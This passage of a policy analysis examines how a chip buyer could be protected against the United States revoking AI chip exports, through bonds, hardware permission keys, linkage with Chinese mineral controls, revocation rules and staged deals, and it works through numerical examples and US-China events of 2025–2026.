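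Washington would find it hardest to hold back the chips if they were already in China under international guard. But China could then overpower the guards, so Washington would be relying on China's restraint, which it wanted to avoid.

### A bond the supplier would lose

Unlike chips, money doesn't become obsolete or need an export licence. Under a performance bond in construction, a bank or insurer pays the customer if the builder fails to do the work. A chip supplier could similarly deposit money with a third party, which would pay the buyer if the supplier cut off its chips even though the buyer had kept the terms.

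In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.6, the supplier's net gain from breaking its promise is $12.5 billion, so the bond must be at least that large. Damages of that size would also deter a breach in theory, but an American court might take fifteen years to award them, while a third party holding the bond could pay it out within days.

This assumes that officials feel the loss of the bond in full. They may not, because an earlier government paid the deposit, and keeping the deal only gets it back later. If the contract returns a deposit of *B* after *n* years, officials today value it at 0.6ⁿ·*B*. The deposit must then be at least 12.5/0.6ⁿ:

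| Years until the supplier gets its money back | Deposit needed, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 160.8 |

Interest would lower these figures only slightly. A deposit returned in ten years would hardly restrain a government that cares mostly about the next two. A guarantee avoids this problem because a bank pays the buyer and immediately bills the supplier, so officials face a new cost instead of a lost refund. But without collateral, which would be another deposit, no bank would guarantee $12.5 billion that the United States might refuse to repay.

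Who receives the money also matters. If the buyer gets it, the buyer can accept a higher revocation risk, as with damages, but also has a reason to provoke a cut-off or falsely claim one. If the money goes to a charity, the supplier has the same reason to keep its promise and the buyer has no reason to lie. The buyer would still only accept a risk of up to 26%, but the bond should lower the actual risk.

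Congress would have to provide the money, most obviously from the government's share of Nvidia's licensed sales. At the recent rate of about $2.4 billion a year, the account would reach $12.5 billion after a little over five years. The bond would be too small at first, so the buyer would want to disclose its data centres in stages as the account grew.

The buyer should insist that each instalment arrive before the disclosure it covers. In the 1981 settlement, Iran set aside $1 billion to pay American claimants and promised to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken its obligation.

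A commercial bank would make a poor holder, because nearly all large banks depend on dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar transactions for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Washington has also interfered directly with performance guarantees. During the hostage crisis, the US Treasury let American contractors stop their banks from paying guarantees given to Iranian customers before the 1979 revolution, as long as the contractors recorded the debt in a blocked account.

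A better choice might be the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which takes deposits from central banks and has treaty immunities against seizure. The American and Chinese central banks are both members. If the deposit were in gold or euros, American banks wouldn't have to process the payment. Its staff would still face pressure from the American government, but they would have to resist it only until the transfer was complete. A third party holding chips, however, would need American cooperation for as long as the chips needed support.

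### Chips that run only with permission

Keys could protect both sides after the chips have reached the buyer. In several published designs, a chip works only while it has an unexpired digital permission. The designers call this a licence, but it is separate from an export licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the permissions to temporary passwords. Each permission unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets another.

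*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) explains how to add this to existing chips by updating their built-in software. A permission is a small file that names one chip, allows it a set number of clock cycles and carries a regulator's digital signature. The chip checks the signature, records that it has used the permission, counts down the cycles as it works and halts at zero. Petrie's sample permission allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week.

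The design is meant to disable smuggled chips, so Petrie treats stockpiling permissions as an attack. An owner with unused permissions could keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. As a defence, the regulator can demand proof that the owner has used the old permissions before it issues more.

A buyer that feared revocation would want a stockpile of permissions. If it held them itself, however, it could expel the inspectors and keep using the chips until the permissions ran out. The supplier could instead sign a year's permissions when it shipped the chips and leave them with a third party, which would pass on a month's worth at a time unless inspectors found a breach. In the example, the stored permissions would protect the buyer about as well as a notice period of the same length.

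A later and more secure design makes stockpiling permissions harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny circuits in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a permission signed for that number, and its allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. Nobody can sign for a number that doesn't exist yet, so the third party would need a working key and would have to answer requests every few days. One variant replaces the random numbers with a counter, which is predictable, so a key holder could in principle sign years of permissions in advance.

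### Who holds the keys

Instead of storing permissions, the two governments could share the power to issue them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could require signatures from one government or several before letting the chip work. Suppose the supplier, the buyer and a third party each hold a key:

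| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Who can stop the chips | Position of the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier's | The supplier | Completely exposed |
| All three | Any one of the three | Exposed to the supplier and the third party |
| Any two | Any two acting together | Safe unless the third party sides with the supplier |
| Any one | Only all three together | Safe even if it cheats |

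Requiring signatures from any two of the three parties comes closest to escrow, and cryptocurrency traders who don't trust each other already use this arrangement. If Washington stopped signing without good reason, the buyer and the third party could keep the chips running. If the buyer expelled the inspectors, Washington and the third party could both withhold their signatures, and the chips would stop.

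This could also let the supplier deliver more chips at the start, because a buyer that then shut out the inspectors would lose the use of the chips. The chips could work in the buyer's data centres instead of ageing in a warehouse. Newer, better chips would still need export licences, so the keys would protect only the chips the buyer already had.

The processor's rules would also need updating, and Aarne and Petrie worry that one government could gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign the next version. They suggest letting a majority, or even a single government, extend the current rules. But a government that could do this alone might agree to stricter rules and then secretly keep some of its own chips on the old ones. They also discuss chips that always allow some basic computing, such as running approved models, so that a buyer that lost its permissions could keep serving its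 customers.

None of this helps if someone has another way to stop the chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip's built-in software determines whose signature the chip accepts. Nvidia signs that software, so Washington could order Nvidia to change it. The 2025 design fixes the accepted keys in the circuit at the factory, which prevents anyone from changing them later but also makes it hard to replace a third party that turns out to be unreliable.

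The buyer would also want to check the chips for hidden circuits. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one. They also propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every plant involved. For Nvidia's chips, that would mean admitting Chinese monitors to factories in Taiwan.

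### Keys, American law and the wait for working chips

Permissions are easier than chips to get past an export ban, because a holder can send them by email. American rules already restrict handing over passwords or decryption keys that open controlled software or technology, and BIS could write a similar rule for chip permissions. It could then punish a third party that kept signing permissions. But it couldn't recall permissions already stored on the buyer's chips, so permissions issued in advance would withstand American pressure better than a signing key held in another country.

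The technology isn't ready for a deal between rival states. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed hardware-enforced permissions and the sealed-enclosure design as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. For on-chip metering, which such permissions rely on, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four more years before enough chips had it. Even if the work had begun that month, it would take until late 2031 at the earliest. Petrie estimated in 2024 that the software version could be ready within a year, but the H100's existing security features don't protect the processor from physical tampering. China has laboratories capable of such tampering, though probably not on thousands of chips at a time.

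Shared keys are further off. The same review calls them speculative, and one of its open questions is what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. A deal that uses shared keys to guard against revocation would need to answer that first, because a supplier that wanted to cut off the buyer would stop signing.

Location checks are much closer to use. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would make certain overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Earlier that month, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The supplier may therefore be able to check the buyer's chips years before the buyer can get keys that would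 stop the supplier from disabling them. A buyer that signs before those keys are available would do better to ask for a bond.

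## Tying chip access to other issues

A bond ties up billions of dollars before the first chip ships. Existing dealings between the United States and China could serve the same purpose, because either side could end them. China sells minerals that American factories need and buys American soybeans, and each country has suspended trade restrictions on the other. If Beijing made some of these benefits depend on chip access, Washington would start to lose them as soon as it broke its promise. This is called issue linkage, and the two governments have practised a loose form of it since 2025.

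### How a second issue supports a promise

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linking issues lets two governments exchange concessions when neither can pay the other. The negotiation scholar James Sebenius added in 1983 that a new issue can make an agreement possible but can also prevent one that was within reach. According to *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage*, all three stressed that linked talks take more resources to conduct.

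*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) explains the three kinds of linkage that Giovanni Maggi (2016) distinguishes. Negotiation linkage puts two issues into one bargain. Participation linkage uses the benefits of one agreement to draw countries into another. Enforcement linkage punishes a breach on one issue by ending cooperation on another, and this is the kind that could protect a chip buyer.

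The European Union already gives extra tariff cuts to vulnerable developing countries that ratify certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and let outsiders monitor how they apply them. But the EU sets the terms alone and can withdraw the cuts, so a country that accepts the terms is in much the same position as the holder of an American chip licence.

Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, models two countries that deal with each other repeatedly on several issues. On some issues, a country would lose far more from the other's punishment than it would gain from a breach. Spagnolo calls this difference "slack enforcing power". Linking issues lets the countries use it to sustain a deal that would fail on its own.

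In the running example, the chip deal fails on its own at a discount factor of 0.6. Suppose the two sides add a second deal, in which the supplier does not impose tariffs and the buyer keeps exporting minerals. The supplier would gain $10 billion by breaking this second deal but would lose future benefits worth $25 billion (about $16.7 billion a year).

| Deal | Gain from breach, $ billion | Value of the future, $ billion | Advantage from keeping it, $ billion |
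| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips for verification | 20 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| Tariff restraint for minerals | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Both, joined | 30 | 32.5 | +2.5 |

When the two deals are linked, a supplier that breaks one promise loses both deals, so it has no reason to keep the other promise. The supplier will therefore keep its promises only if keeping both is worth more to it than breaking both. Here keeping both is worth $2.5 billion more, so both promises hold.

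That margin is small. At a discount factor of 0.58, the value suggested by the American record, future cooperation on both deals is worth $29.9 billion and the supplier would narrowly prefer to break both. It would also prefer to break both if the gain from revoking chips rose above $22.5 billion. In either case, the tariff and mineral deal would fail too, although it would have held comfortably alone.

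The second issue also has to differ from the first. In work on companies that collude in several markets, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved in 1990 that linking identical, independent issues gains nothing, because the temptation to break the deal grows as fast as the punishment for breaking it. With two copies of the chip deal, the temptation would be $40 billion and the punishment $15 billion. Linking chips to chipmaking machines would therefore probably do little, because Washington's temptation is similar in both.

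A supplier might also gain more from cutting off chips during a tariff war than from doing the two in different years. If breaking both deals together brought $35 billion instead of $30 billion, linking them would no longer deter the supplier from breaking them. Spagnolo suggests putting such issues under separate agencies that can't act together, and requiring by law that parliament approve any change to the arrangement. American practice is nearly the opposite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade talks with China, and his department helped to direct the chip rule of November 2026.

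### Evidence from military alliances

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared European alliance talks that failed with talks that succeeded. By one of his estimates, offering economic cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points for talks between 1860 and 1945. He found no such benefit for 1815 to 1859.

It is easier to get a state to sign an agreement than to get it to comply. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests compliance by looking at buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. These states are so likely to be invaded that an ally has good reason to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliances, and fewer attacks by third parties.

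This is encouraging for linkage, but governments may add trade terms mainly to alliances they already intend to keep. The states in these alliances also wanted each other to survive, whereas a chip supplier and its buyer are rivals, and some officials on the supplier's side would be glad if the deal failed.

### What the buyer pays for the link

If chip access is tied to another deal, a failure in that deal can end chip access too. Suppose chip access alone has a 10% risk of revocation each year, the mineral deal has a separate 20% risk of collapse, and either failure ends both. The chance that both survive the year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the joint risk is 28%, above the buyer's limit of about 26%. Linking the two reduces the value of access from $52.6 billion to $28.4 billion, which is less than the $30 billion the buyer can't recover.

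This assumes that linkage leaves the chip risk at 10%, but its purpose is to lower that risk. With a 20% risk from minerals, the buyer would sign only if the chip risk fell to about 7%. Even then, it would be worse off than without the link, because the minerals risk alone exceeds the original 10%. A buyer that starts from the rough 39% in the American record gains from the link if the chip risk falls below about 24%, but it should still refuse to sign until that risk is down to about 7%.

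The two risks may overlap. If Washington would stop the chips only in years when the mineral deal collapsed anyway, the joint risk would be just 20%, and the buyer could accept it. Linkage therefore adds the least risk for the buyer when one large quarrel would end both deals even if they were not linked.

The supplier's promise also becomes less credible, because the $32.5 billion leaves out the risk of a collapse unrelated to chips. If officials expect a 20% chance of one each year, their discount factor drops from 0.6 to 0.48. The joint future is then worth $20 billion, less than the $30 billion they would gain by breaking both promises.

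A buyer might ask for a one-way link, so that a chip cut-off would end mineral sales but a dispute over minerals wouldn't end chip sales. This would protect chip sales only on paper, because once the mineral deal had collapsed, it would no longer give the supplier a reason to keep its chip promise, and the supplier would again be weighing $20 billion against $7.5 billion. A one-way link therefore needs another safeguard, such as a bond that pays out if the supplier uses a mineral dispute as an excuse to cut off chips.

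### The truce and its deadlines

In practice, chip access became tied to other issues through retaliation. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of advanced memory chips and chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors, and antimony is used in ammunition and flame retardants. In April 2025, during the tariff war, China began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. Easing the restrictions on magnets was then part of the deal that allowed H20 chip sales to China to resume.

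The next round was quicker. After Washington extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed firms in September 2025, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls in October, adding industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur that month, and Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Both sides suspended their newest controls for a year and kept a 24% tariff on hold. China also promised to buy American farm goods, including 25 million tonnes of soybeans.

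The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced an extension of only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the governments explored a bigger deal. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he thought China was meeting its soybean pledge but falling short on other farm products. At the Washington summit that week, the governments also agreed to a coal deal for 2027 and 2028, a working group on agriculture and talks on cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

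A state can only punish a breach by withdrawing something it actually provides, so a list this long may be weaker linkage than it looks. By the Shenzhen summit in November, the two sides had still not set a date for the tariff cuts. Trade agreements elsewhere have the same weakness. Conconi cites a comparison in which 14 EU agreements had almost four times as many provisions on matters outside the World Trade Organization's remit as 14 American ones, but many of the EU provisions weren't legally enforceable.

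None of the main suspensions lapsed in November 2026. Both governments renewed theirs, and Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, gives the fullest list:

| What the government is holding back | Government | Until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An additional 24% tariff on American goods (a 10% tariff stays) | China | 10 January 2027 |
| The rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
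| Port fees on ships linked to the United States | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Restrictions on 27 American companies and organisations | China | 10 January 2027 |
| The ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 January 2027 |
| The blacklist rule on affiliates | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | 9 January 2027 |

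The United States also extended 178 exemptions from its other tariffs on Chinese goods. By then US courts had struck down the emergency tariffs that were part of the original bargain, and China's tariff commission noted that the US government planned to replace them under a different law. A concession tied to another issue can evidently disappear even if both governments keep their word.

The affiliates rule is the only item on the list that directly concerns access to American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) renewed the pause on that rule without notice or comment, and the bureau could presumably end it the same way. The truce has no terms on licences for the H200.

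Two-month terms would be a poor basis for a data centre because the deal would come up for renewal six times a year. Even with a 95% chance of success each time, the yearly risk of the deal lapsing would be 26.5%, just above the buyer's limit in the example. With one renewal a year, the risk would be 5%. Short terms also let either side end the deal by doing nothing, as a US president could in the Iran deal by not renewing the sanctions waivers.

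### China's mineral licences as the counterpart

American manufacturers that buy Chinese minerals are in roughly the same position as a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips. Both depend on permission that a rival government can withdraw on security grounds. China suspended its gallium ban, but its exporters still need licences, so American buyers have no right to the metal. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout the suspension.

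Beijing has gone slightly further than Washington in one respect. Its Commerce Ministry says it will approve applications from the companies and organisations whose restrictions it has suspended, if the applications meet its requirements. That is close to the "shall" that a chip buyer would want in an American statute, although the ministry sets the requirements and the promise expires in January.

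Banning mineral exports has an advantage as a punishment over banning chip exports, because factories use up minerals and feel the ban when stocks run out, whereas chips already delivered keep working for years. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if the truce expired, Chinese controls would return automatically and could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighters. The halt was only a possibility, because companies had a year of truce to stockpile minerals such as gallium, which keeps much better in storage than an H200 chip.

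China's leverage is likely to shrink for the same reasons that buyers turn away from American chips. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. Building a refining industry takes years, but in the example a small change would be enough to make the joined deal fail. It would fail if new mines and stockpiles cut the mineral deal's value to the supplier from $25 billion to less than $22.5 billion.

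China also has to keep its ability to stop selling minerals if they are to protect its chip access. A treaty that guaranteed American supplies unconditionally would remove the penalty for breaking the chip promise, so the order of the talks matters. Conconi describes a similar case from Brian Copeland's work on trade and pollution, in which exporters of polluting goods want free trade settled first because it gives them more bargaining power in the environmental talks that follow. Washington has reason to want a long-term mineral agreement first and a discussion of chips later, while Beijing should want both in one agreement.

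### Restraint or hostage-taking

On 16 November 2026, a week after the two governments renewed the truce, Washington announced its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

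China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead it extended the suspension by two months, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 24 November. The suspension now ends seventeen days after the truce expires, so Beijing can see what happens to the truce before deciding whether to reinstate the ban.

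People who think mutual dependence restrains both governments can cite that decision and the events of autumn 2025, when each side imposed a severe control and then suspended it within weeks because of what the other could do. The pause on the affiliates rule has now lasted more than a year, including the weeks when the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive made it popular in Washington to be tough on China.

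But the restraint in November 2026 was mostly one-sided. China's hold over minerals didn't stop the United States from issuing the chip rule. It may have made the rule milder. Direct sales of H200s stayed legal, and Trump, according to China Money Network, seemed to separate limits on the most advanced chips from continued sales of weaker ones. The US government's 25% share of those sales could explain the milder rule just as well.

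The other view is that bargaining makes chip access depend on disputes unrelated to the buyer's behaviour. The return of the H20 in July 2025 supports this view, though it also shows linkage working. Chinese customers would presumably have waited longer if the talks on magnets had gone badly, and how they used the chips made no difference.

If the H200 licences had been part of the truce in September 2026, Bessent's complaint about farm purchases would have given Washington a reason to suspend them. More disputes are coming, as lawmakers are close to a deal on banning Chinese cars and a new Congress takes office a week before the January deadline. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats were signalling they would press for stricter controls on high-end AI chips.

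The November rule doesn't fit either view well. It came out of a scandal and a dispute between departments in Washington, and no bargain with China had put it at risk or protected it. Linkage restrains people who would feel the loss if a bargain broke down, but an official angry about Megaspeed isn't responsible for the supply of gallium, and neither is a senator on the Banking Committee. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration, which is why they value their relationship with Trump so highly. If they are right, the link depends on Trump's control over his own government and may not outlast his presidency.

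Beijing said that the rule broke the leaders' understanding, but the published terms of the truce didn't cover rented chips, so Washington could disagree. The suspension of the affiliates rule held up better because the two governments had agreed to it explicitly, alongside the suspension of the rare-earth controls and with the same end date. One truce is slim evidence, but it suggests how to link chips to other issues. The agreement should name the chip licences and the minerals in the same text and give them the same term, in years instead of months. It should leave out soybeans and coal, because each extra issue makes collapse more likely.

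## Writing the rules for when access may be cut off

An agreement that covers both chips and minerals also has to specify when the supplier may stop chip shipments. The supplier must be able to stop them when the buyer cheats, or the inspections are of little use. But if it can also stop them for any other reason, the buyer has hardly more protection than an ordinary export licence would give.

Allowing revocation only for a breach also gives the buyer more reason to comply. In the running example, suppose cheating raises the yearly risk of revocation to 60%, which makes access to the chips worth $15.6 billion. If the supplier revokes at will and an honest buyer faces the roughly 39% risk from the American record, its access is worth $22.2 billion, so cheating costs it only about $6.5 billion. If the rules cut the honest buyer's risk to 10%, its access is worth $52.6 billion and cheating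 costs it $37 billion.

### From suspicion to cut-off

The agreement would start with a list of breaches that justify stopping deliveries, such as an undeclared data centre, chips missing from their registered site, a refused inspection or tampering with the verification. The list has to be closed, because a phrase like "or other serious concerns" would restore the supplier's discretion. Naming reasons that don't justify a cutoff would also help, above all trade disputes and the conduct of companies outside the deal. Without that clause, another scandal like Megaspeed could end access for everyone.

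Someone then has to decide whether a breach has happened. If the supplier decides alone, it can call anything a breach, and if both governments must agree, the buyer can block every finding. A panel with a chair from a third country avoids both problems, but it would still depend on inspectors who make mistakes. Suppose they visit four times a year, and each visit has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach. If every report led to a cutoff, an honest buyer would have an 18.5% chance each year of losing access by mistake, which is most of the 26% risk it can accept.

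Requiring a second team to confirm each report would lower that risk to about 1%, provided the teams made their mistakes independently. It would also let more real breaches through. If each team catches a real breach 70% of the time, both catch it only 49% of the time. Over four visits, though, they would still have about a 93% chance of confirming a breach that continued all year. (Two teams that share equipment and intelligence would also share some errors, so the real figures would be less favourable.)

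Some breaches are easy to correct. A company that forgot to update the chip register can do so in a day, so a 60-day deadline would be generous, but nobody can undo a secret training run. For serious breaches, the supplier could pause deliveries at once while the panel investigates, but the agreement should limit the length of the pause, because an indefinite pause would amount to a cut-off.

The supplier also needs penalties short of ending the deal. Otherwise it will probably ignore small breaches until it is angry enough to end everything. It could begin by holding back chips for the data centre at fault, then for the company that owns it, and stop all sales only if the buyer's government was involved or refused to act.

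The agreement must also cover chips already in use. The American rule of November 2026 affected such chips by restricting what data centres abroad may do for Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. A buyer would want a promise that delivered chips will keep running and receiving security updates unless inspectors find that those particular chips were part of the breach.

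### The Validated End-User programme

The United States has already traded access for inspection in China, though with chipmaking equipment instead of AI chips. In June 2007 BIS created the Validated End-User programme, which let approved companies receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the companies had to accept visits from American officials.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes other agencies, decides which companies to admit to the programme and which to remove. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to admit a company but needs only a majority to remove one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets out what a company must show to qualify, then, in a sentence that doesn't mention a breach, makes its status "subject to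 revision, suspension or revocation entirely or in part".

BIS admitted the first five companies before it had a workable agreement with Beijing on end-use visits. In September 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, urged Commerce to suspend the programme in China until it had one. According to GAO, Commerce replied that it could rely on a classified understanding on visits from 2004. But FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reports that this understanding required companies to provide statements that the new programme otherwise didn't.

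The Washington Times (2008) reported that China was refusing inspections that December as an infringement of its sovereignty. American officials had drafted an order that would suspend all five companies but state that they weren't to blame. The governments reached a new agreement in January 2009, and American officials then began their visits, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). Beijing would surely raise the same objection to data-centre inspections, but in this case it relented within weeks when companies stood to lose access. The agreement is classified, however, so outsiders can't tell how much the inspectors may see.

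The programme later became important for South Korean chipmakers. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave their Chinese factories temporary waivers, and in 2023 it widened their Validated End-User status. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that this effectively let SK Hynix import American equipment indefinitely.

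The indefinite authorisations lasted about two years. On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would remove the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix from the validated end-user programme, including one in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (BIS, 2025) alleges no breach by any of them. In its press release, BIS called the programme a "Biden-era loophole", although it dates from George W. Bush's presidency, and said that ending it would put the companies on a par with their competitors. TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost its status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

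The removal took effect on 31 December, so the companies had four months' notice, far more than Nvidia got for the H20. But they couldn't use the time to correct anything, because BIS hadn't accused them of doing anything wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for both notice and a right to keep its access if it fixes the problem.

BIS expected the change to bring 1,000 extra licence applications a year. To avoid that, Washington moved to annual approvals, for which companies list in advance the types and quantities of equipment they need, according to TrendForce. In December 2025 it approved shipments to Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. These licences let the factories keep running but not expand or upgrade.

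The meaning of "expand" soon became important for SK Hynix, which wants to install machines in an empty cleanroom in Dalian. The company argues that this isn't expansion because the room already exists. Washington seems to disagree but hasn't formally refused. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that executives of SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. In early November they were also still negotiating the licence for routine equipment in 2027.

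On 4 December Solidigm dropped its plan to spend about $45 billion on two New York factories, which it had made conditional on approval for Dalian, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A weak market for memory chips also contributed. The annual licences never covered expansion, so Washington hadn't broken a promise. But a chip agreement should define its terms more carefully and specify what happens if an official neither grants nor refuses a licence.

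The uncertainty may also encourage companies to buy early. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that both companies were raising spending on equipment for their Chinese factories through 2027 while future access to Western tools became less predictable. A chip buyer that expected a cut-off would likewise try to get as many chips as possible at the start, which a supplier that delivers in batches wants to prevent.

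Accepting inspection didn't secure the three chipmakers' status, even though all of them come from friendly places. A Chinese company could hardly expect better under the same rules. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the programme to data centres and promised to judge them by "detailed and verifiable criteria" (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). A chip deal could use these criteria as a model for admission, but the committee's rules make no exception for data centres, so a majority of its members could remove a data centre too.

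### End-use visits and the Unverified List

BIS had more success with a policy of telling companies what would happen if it couldn't inspect them. Its Unverified List names companies whose legitimacy it hasn't been able to confirm, and exporters need more paperwork or a licence to supply them. BIS added 64 Chinese companies to the list in 2022, 33 in February and 31 in October (China Daily, 2023).

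With the October additions, BIS announced two deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, the company goes on the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist, as *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* explains. Both steps apply even if the company was willing to cooperate. The policy was aimed at Beijing, which decided whether the checks took place.

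Beijing responded. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes the BIS official Kevin Kurland, who said that China hadn't allowed a check in over two years before the change, but that BIS completed more than 130 in the year after it. (He may have exaggerated the contrast a little, because BIS removed nine Chinese companies from the list after checks on the very day it announced the policy.) Companies that passed got the benefit:

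| Date | Chinese companies removed from the Unverified List after checks |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 25 or 26, depending on the account |
| August 2023 | 27 |

That makes about 60 removals in less than a year, nearly as many as BIS had added in 2022. BIS also carried out its threat against those who didn't cooperate, moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

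This is the best evidence that rules with a clear condition, a deadline and a way to regain access can get American inspectors into China. Diplomacy may have helped with the timing. BIS announced the August removals one day before China confirmed that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would visit, according to China Daily. The checks were also less intrusive than those a chip deal would need, because confirming that a company is genuine and has the goods it ordered reveals much less than studying what a data centre computes.

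Passing a check didn't protect a company from other restrictions either. On the day of the December removals, BIS added 36 names to the Entity List over military links, human rights and the risk of diversion (*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). An honest company could leave the Unverified List and still be added to the Entity List for an unrelated reason. To prevent this, a chip agreement would have to make its own list of grounds for cutting off access the only one that applies to the protected sales.

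### Dividing the deal into steps

Even good rules may not hold if the supplier gains enough by ignoring them. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.6, the supplier gains $20 billion by revoking the licences and loses only $7.5 billion in future benefits. Staging divides the deal so that neither side risks too much at once.

Suppose the buyer discloses its data centres in four yearly steps, and the supplier delivers a batch of chips after each one. The $20 billion gain is then divided into four gains of $5 billion. If the supplier keeps what it gained from earlier steps whether or not it revokes, revoking at any step gains it only $5 billion more, less than the $7.5 billion it would lose. The lowest discount factor at which the supplier would keep its promise falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Two steps of $10 billion wouldn't be enough, and three of about $6.7 billion would leave little margin.

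The supplier's yearly benefit might also grow in steps, from $1.25 billion after the first disclosure to the full $5 billion after the fourth. After the first step, those future benefits would be worth about $5.6 billion, which is still just enough.

The buyer's unrecoverable cost of $30 billion splits into four parts of $7.5 billion. If access to chips also grows by a quarter each year, the highest constant revocation risk the buyer can accept remains 26%, because costs and benefits shrink by the same proportion. But if the supplier withdraws after the first step, the buyer loses at most $7.5 billion.

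Staging works less well if the supplier's gain doesn't divide evenly. The table shows what the supplier would gain by revoking after each step, in billions of dollars, when it has $7.5 billion of future benefits to lose:

| Step | Gains divide evenly | The first list reveals most of the information | The buyer grows more dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
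| 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 |

If the buyer's first list of sites reveals most of the information, the deal fails at the first step. The buyer could instead disclose only a quarter of its computing power, but this might not keep the rest hidden. Once American analysts know what a few of the data centres look like from above and who supplies their power equipment, they may be able to find the others.

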